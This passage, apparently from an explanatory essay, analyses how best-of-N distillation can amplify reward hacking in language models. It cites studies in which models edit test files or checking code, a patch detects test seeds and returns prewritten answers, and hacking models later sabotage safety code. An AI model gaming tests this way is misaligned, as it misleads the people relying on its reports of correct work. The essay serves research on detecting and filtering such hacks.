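The cap of N depends on the base model's weights staying fixed. Developers often train the model instead, because best-of-N is expensive and slow. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mental-health chatbot, Ash, whose voice version can't use best-of-N because it would have to finish every candidate answer before speaking. The researchers instead trained a model to give the selected kind of answer in a single draw, which is called distillation.

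### Why a student can exceed the cap

The simplest kind of distillation runs best-of-N on a set of prompts and trains a student model to give the selected answers a high probability. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, the student with the lowest training loss would reproduce best-of-N's output distribution exactly. No answer would then be more than N times as likely as under the base model, so the safety argument for best-of-N would apply to the student too.

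In practice, a model trained on best-of-N outputs sees a limited number of them and has to generalise to all other prompts. Suppose the base model edits the test file in 10% of attempts on a few programming tasks, and in one in a million attempts on all others. Best-of-16 returns such an edit up to 81% of the time on the first group and at most 0.0016% of the time on the second. A model trained on selected outputs from both groups might learn that editing tests is an acceptable way to finish a task. If it then edits tests in 1% of attempts on the second group, the hack is 10,000 times as likely there as in the base model, whereas best-of-16 could make it at most 16 times as likely.

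The training loss does little to prevent this because, as Cohen and colleagues argued, it barely penalises a model for giving a small probability to something that never appears in the data. Imitation also changes weights that all tasks share, which is how errors spread between problems in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

### Repeated rounds

Even a model that exactly reproduces the best-of-N distribution loses most of the protection against reward hacking if the developer repeats the sampling and training. If a share u of the base model's answers score no higher than a given answer, that share becomes uᴺ after one exact round and (uᴺ)ᴺ, or u to the power N², after a second. M exact rounds are therefore equivalent to a single round with Nᴹ draws. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in the design of its method.

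The table shows how this affects a hack that the base model produces once in a million answers and the reward model always ranks first.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent N | Chance of the hack in one answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0004% | 0.6 nats |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 5.9 nats |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6.3% | 10.1 nats |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 65% | 12.9 nats |

Ten rounds of best-of-4 sampling and distillation take 40 draws per training prompt. Getting the same distribution by selection alone would take about a million draws for every answer, which no developer would pay for. That expense had kept N small, and distillation removes the limit. KL divergence is a weak warning sign because it grows by only about 1.4 nats per round, while the cap on how many times more likely an output can become than under the base model quadruples.

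The factor of a million is an upper limit. With 10,000 training prompts, the first round would draw 40,000 answers and have only a 4% chance of including the one-in-a-million hack, so a real student might never be trained on it. Common hacks, however, would be in the training data from the first round.

Repeatedly training on a model's outputs without selecting among them seems much less dangerous. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or misanthropy, then repeatedly trained a new copy of the original model on the previous copy's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 runs, often with a loss of coherence.

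Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs over the original model's. Restarting from the original weights in each cycle mostly stopped the growth. Restarting would help less with exact best-of-N distillation, because the selected answers would still pass the changed traits from one round to the next.

### BoNBoN

The best evidence that a model trained on the selected outputs can stay close to the base model comes from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They proved that no other rule with the same KL divergence from the base model beats best-of-N's win rate by as much as one percentage point. That win rate is N/(N + 1) against the base model, as judged by the score used for selection.

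BoNBoN trains a student in four steps:

1. Draw N answers to each prompt from the base model and score them.
2. Keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.
3. Train the student to give the best answer a high probability.
4. At the same time, train it to widen the gap between the best and worst answers by a fixed amount.

The fixed amount in step 4 is the average gap that exact best-of-N would produce. If π is the student and π₀ the base model, the target is

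$$\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi(y_{\text{worst}})} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worst}})} = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For N = 8 this is 18.1 nats. Best-of-8 raises the log probability of the answers it selects by only 1.2 nats on average, so the other 16.9 nats come from lowering the log probability of the worst answers.

Training only on the best answers barely improved the student. Training only on the gap in probability between the best and worst answers was more efficient, but the student could reach the target by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one fell further. In practice, the lost probability went to very long answers. The student left the best-of-N distribution because the training target doesn't constrain answers outside the pair. BoNBoN combines the two losses so that the best answer can't become unlikely.

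Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on summaries and single-turn conversations, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and values of N up to 8. Models trained with BoNBoN had high win rates, and their answers stayed close to the base model's in length. The comparison methods used pairs of better and worse answers without BoNBoN's combined loss. When models trained with them reached similar win rates, their answers were on average nearly twice as long as before training. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length.

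The experiment has two limits as evidence on reward hacking. It treated an off-the-shelf reward model's score as the true score, so an answer that exploited that model's errors counted as a real win. It also measured drift with averages, which rare hacks barely change.

### Later methods

*BOND* appeared in the same year and changed both the loss and the schedule. Training on winners penalises a student for missing answers that best-of-N gives. Sessa and colleagues added the reverse penalty, for giving answers that best-of-N rarely gives. This works against drift, but the penalty is averaged over the student's answers, so a rare hack adds little to it. If a student gave the e⁻³⁰ hack from the earlier table in 1% of its answers, the reverse penalty with N = 8 would rise by about 0.2 nats.

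Sessa and colleagues' final algorithm, J-BOND, replaces the fixed base model with a running average of the student's recent weights and repeatedly distils best-of-2 from it. An optional penalty keeps the student near that average, but the average itself moves away from the original model. In their tests, the KL divergence from the original rose steadily throughout training. For exact best-of-N, a steady rise in KL divergence means the cap grows exponentially. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several other open-weight models. *Faster WIND* (2024) later proposed a method meant to reduce the computation that repeated distillation requires.

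Another approach still uses best-of-N but trains the model to produce a better set of candidates. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones. Selection can still make any output at most N times as likely, but this limit is now relative to the retrained model, which may already hack more often than the original.

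Zhu and colleagues' chatbot experiments show that a student's results depend heavily on its training loss. The researchers scored candidate replies by predicted user behaviour and trained students on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. They then replayed 1,500 real conversation openings with simulated users, and a separate model predicted whether each user would come back. Every student whose loss compared it with the original model beat the best-of-N system on predicted return, whereas an exact copy of that system would only have matched it.

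One of these students scored well on predicted return even though its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler token. Several students also reversed effects of selection. For instance, best-of-N made users agree with the chatbot more often, but every student that changed the rate of agreement lowered it. Zhu and colleagues argue that this kind of distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can only reweight behaviours the base model already shows. The filler-token student is hard to reconcile with that view, unless "already shows" covers every string to which the base model assigns a probability above zero.

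In a more extreme case from robotics, Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, had a simulated robot arm choose the highest-scoring of eight sampled actions, and it completed a tool-hanging task 91% of the time. Student models trained to increase the score directly had success rates near zero at every setting, although they eventually matched selection on an easier task. Because these students followed the score's gradient, their failure is better evidence about optimising a learned score than about copying its selections.

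### Wrong answers in the training data

Developers of coding models often keep the attempts that pass a set of tests and train on those. The model is then also trained to imitate any incorrect attempts that passed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these false positives there are. Its first version appeared in June 2026, and a later one added training data.

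The main dataset contains 5,016 records of agents fixing software bugs, and all the fixes passed their tests. Its creators used it to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan set aside the patches that were identical to the reference fixes and examined one remaining patch per task from 12 software projects. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both the patch and the reference fix.

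Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. A model classified 60 of these as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless differences, such as in ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

| Training set | Patches checked | Different on a case in the bug report | Judged wrong |
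|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (for SWE-agent-LM-32B) | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not given | 2.3% |

The last column depends on which model reviewed the patches. In SWE-smith, a second model marked 56 of the same 60 fixes as wrong, plus 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4% if we count only fixes that both models marked wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. No person labelled any of these patches, and a script with a dozen inputs can miss errors. The first two rows also exclude patches identical to the reference, so the rates for the complete sets would be slightly lower.

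Most of the wrong fixes Rajan describes look like ordinary mistakes, such as a program that loads 400 of 589 components. Others are plainly hacks, including a patch that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prewritten table. Rajan doesn't claim that the trained models became worse, which would take a training experiment to show.

### From a training example to a habit

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so returning a hack on one prompt doesn't make the hack more likely on the next. A developer who finds a fault in the reward model can switch to a different one and get better selections immediately. But if a model trained on the selected outputs has learned the hack, replacing the reward model doesn't remove it, and the trained model may use the hack on tasks that the reward model never scored.

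*Countdown-Code* tested whether a few examples are enough to teach a model to reward hack. Its puzzles ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, but a model can also pass by editing the puzzle or the checking code. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 15,599 passing attempts, and about 1.2% of them were hacks. Smaller models from other developers were trained on these attempts, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing.

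Right after distillation, the students almost never hacked. After reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacked in more than 96% of cases, although neither had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Counting hacks before reinforcement learning would have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero with the same data. Because frequent hacking appeared only after reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't show that distillation alone produces it.

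*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, looked at behaviour outside the hacked tasks. Its prompts include the writing tasks with exploitable grading that Khursheed and colleagues later used as a test. Its example answers exploit the grading. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Taylor and colleagues removed all examples with harmful content before fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the rest. GPT-4.1 still developed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

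Later studies found similar effects with reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in open-weight models, and reinforcement learning caused more of it than imitation with the same number of samples. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training models on synthetic documents failed to prevent the misalignment from spreading.

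Learned hacking doesn't always transfer to other tasks. When Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on hackable coding tasks, its hack rate on altered programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, but it rose only slightly on the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts. Most of the answers to those prompts in Taylor and colleagues' training data were hacks, whereas Rajan found that a few percent of the fixes in real datasets were wrong. *Countdown-Code* used a realistic share of hacks but did not test for misalignment beyond further hacking. I would therefore not infer broad misalignment from a few bad examples in a distillation set.

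In the closest test of ordinary distillation, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that a separate reward model had selected. The result was mildly reassuring for models that already reward-hacked. Their misalignment fell in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 6.2 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. Other kinds of misaligned models responded differently, so the paper recommends auditing such selection as a step that can change a model's alignment.

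### Filtering before training

Distillation has one safety advantage over best-of-N, which is that developers can spend weeks inspecting a training set and removing problems, whereas a chatbot's user receives the selected answer immediately. In *Countdown-Code*, hacks made up 1.2% of the training set, and removing them before distillation kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It also gave the highest rate of correct solutions of any remedy tested, about 78%.

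Such checks can be cheap when reference solutions exist. Rajan's audit of Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51. A second pass through SWE-smith raised the number of wrong fixes to 324, and the audit then produced working tests for 290 of them, meaning tests that accept the reference fix and reject the wrong one. The tests also need checking, since 62% of the model-written tests in an earlier trial rejected the correct fix.

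Filtering can also work during training. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's scores of the student's answers. The teacher gave high scores to some rare, defective answers, and training made them common until performance collapsed. Excluding those answers from the updates let training recover. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used demonstrations that included 10% bad examples. It kept those examples but added a learned reward based on the demonstrations as a whole, and the resulting model did very little reward hacking.

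All of this depends on recognising the bad answers. *Countdown-Code* could compute the true score of every attempt, and Rajan had a reference fix for every bug, but a developer distilling essays or advice has neither. Inspecting the data also can't reveal behaviour that first appears in the student, such as the very long answers in Gui and colleagues' experiment. The developer can find such behaviour only by sampling from the student on prompts outside the training set.
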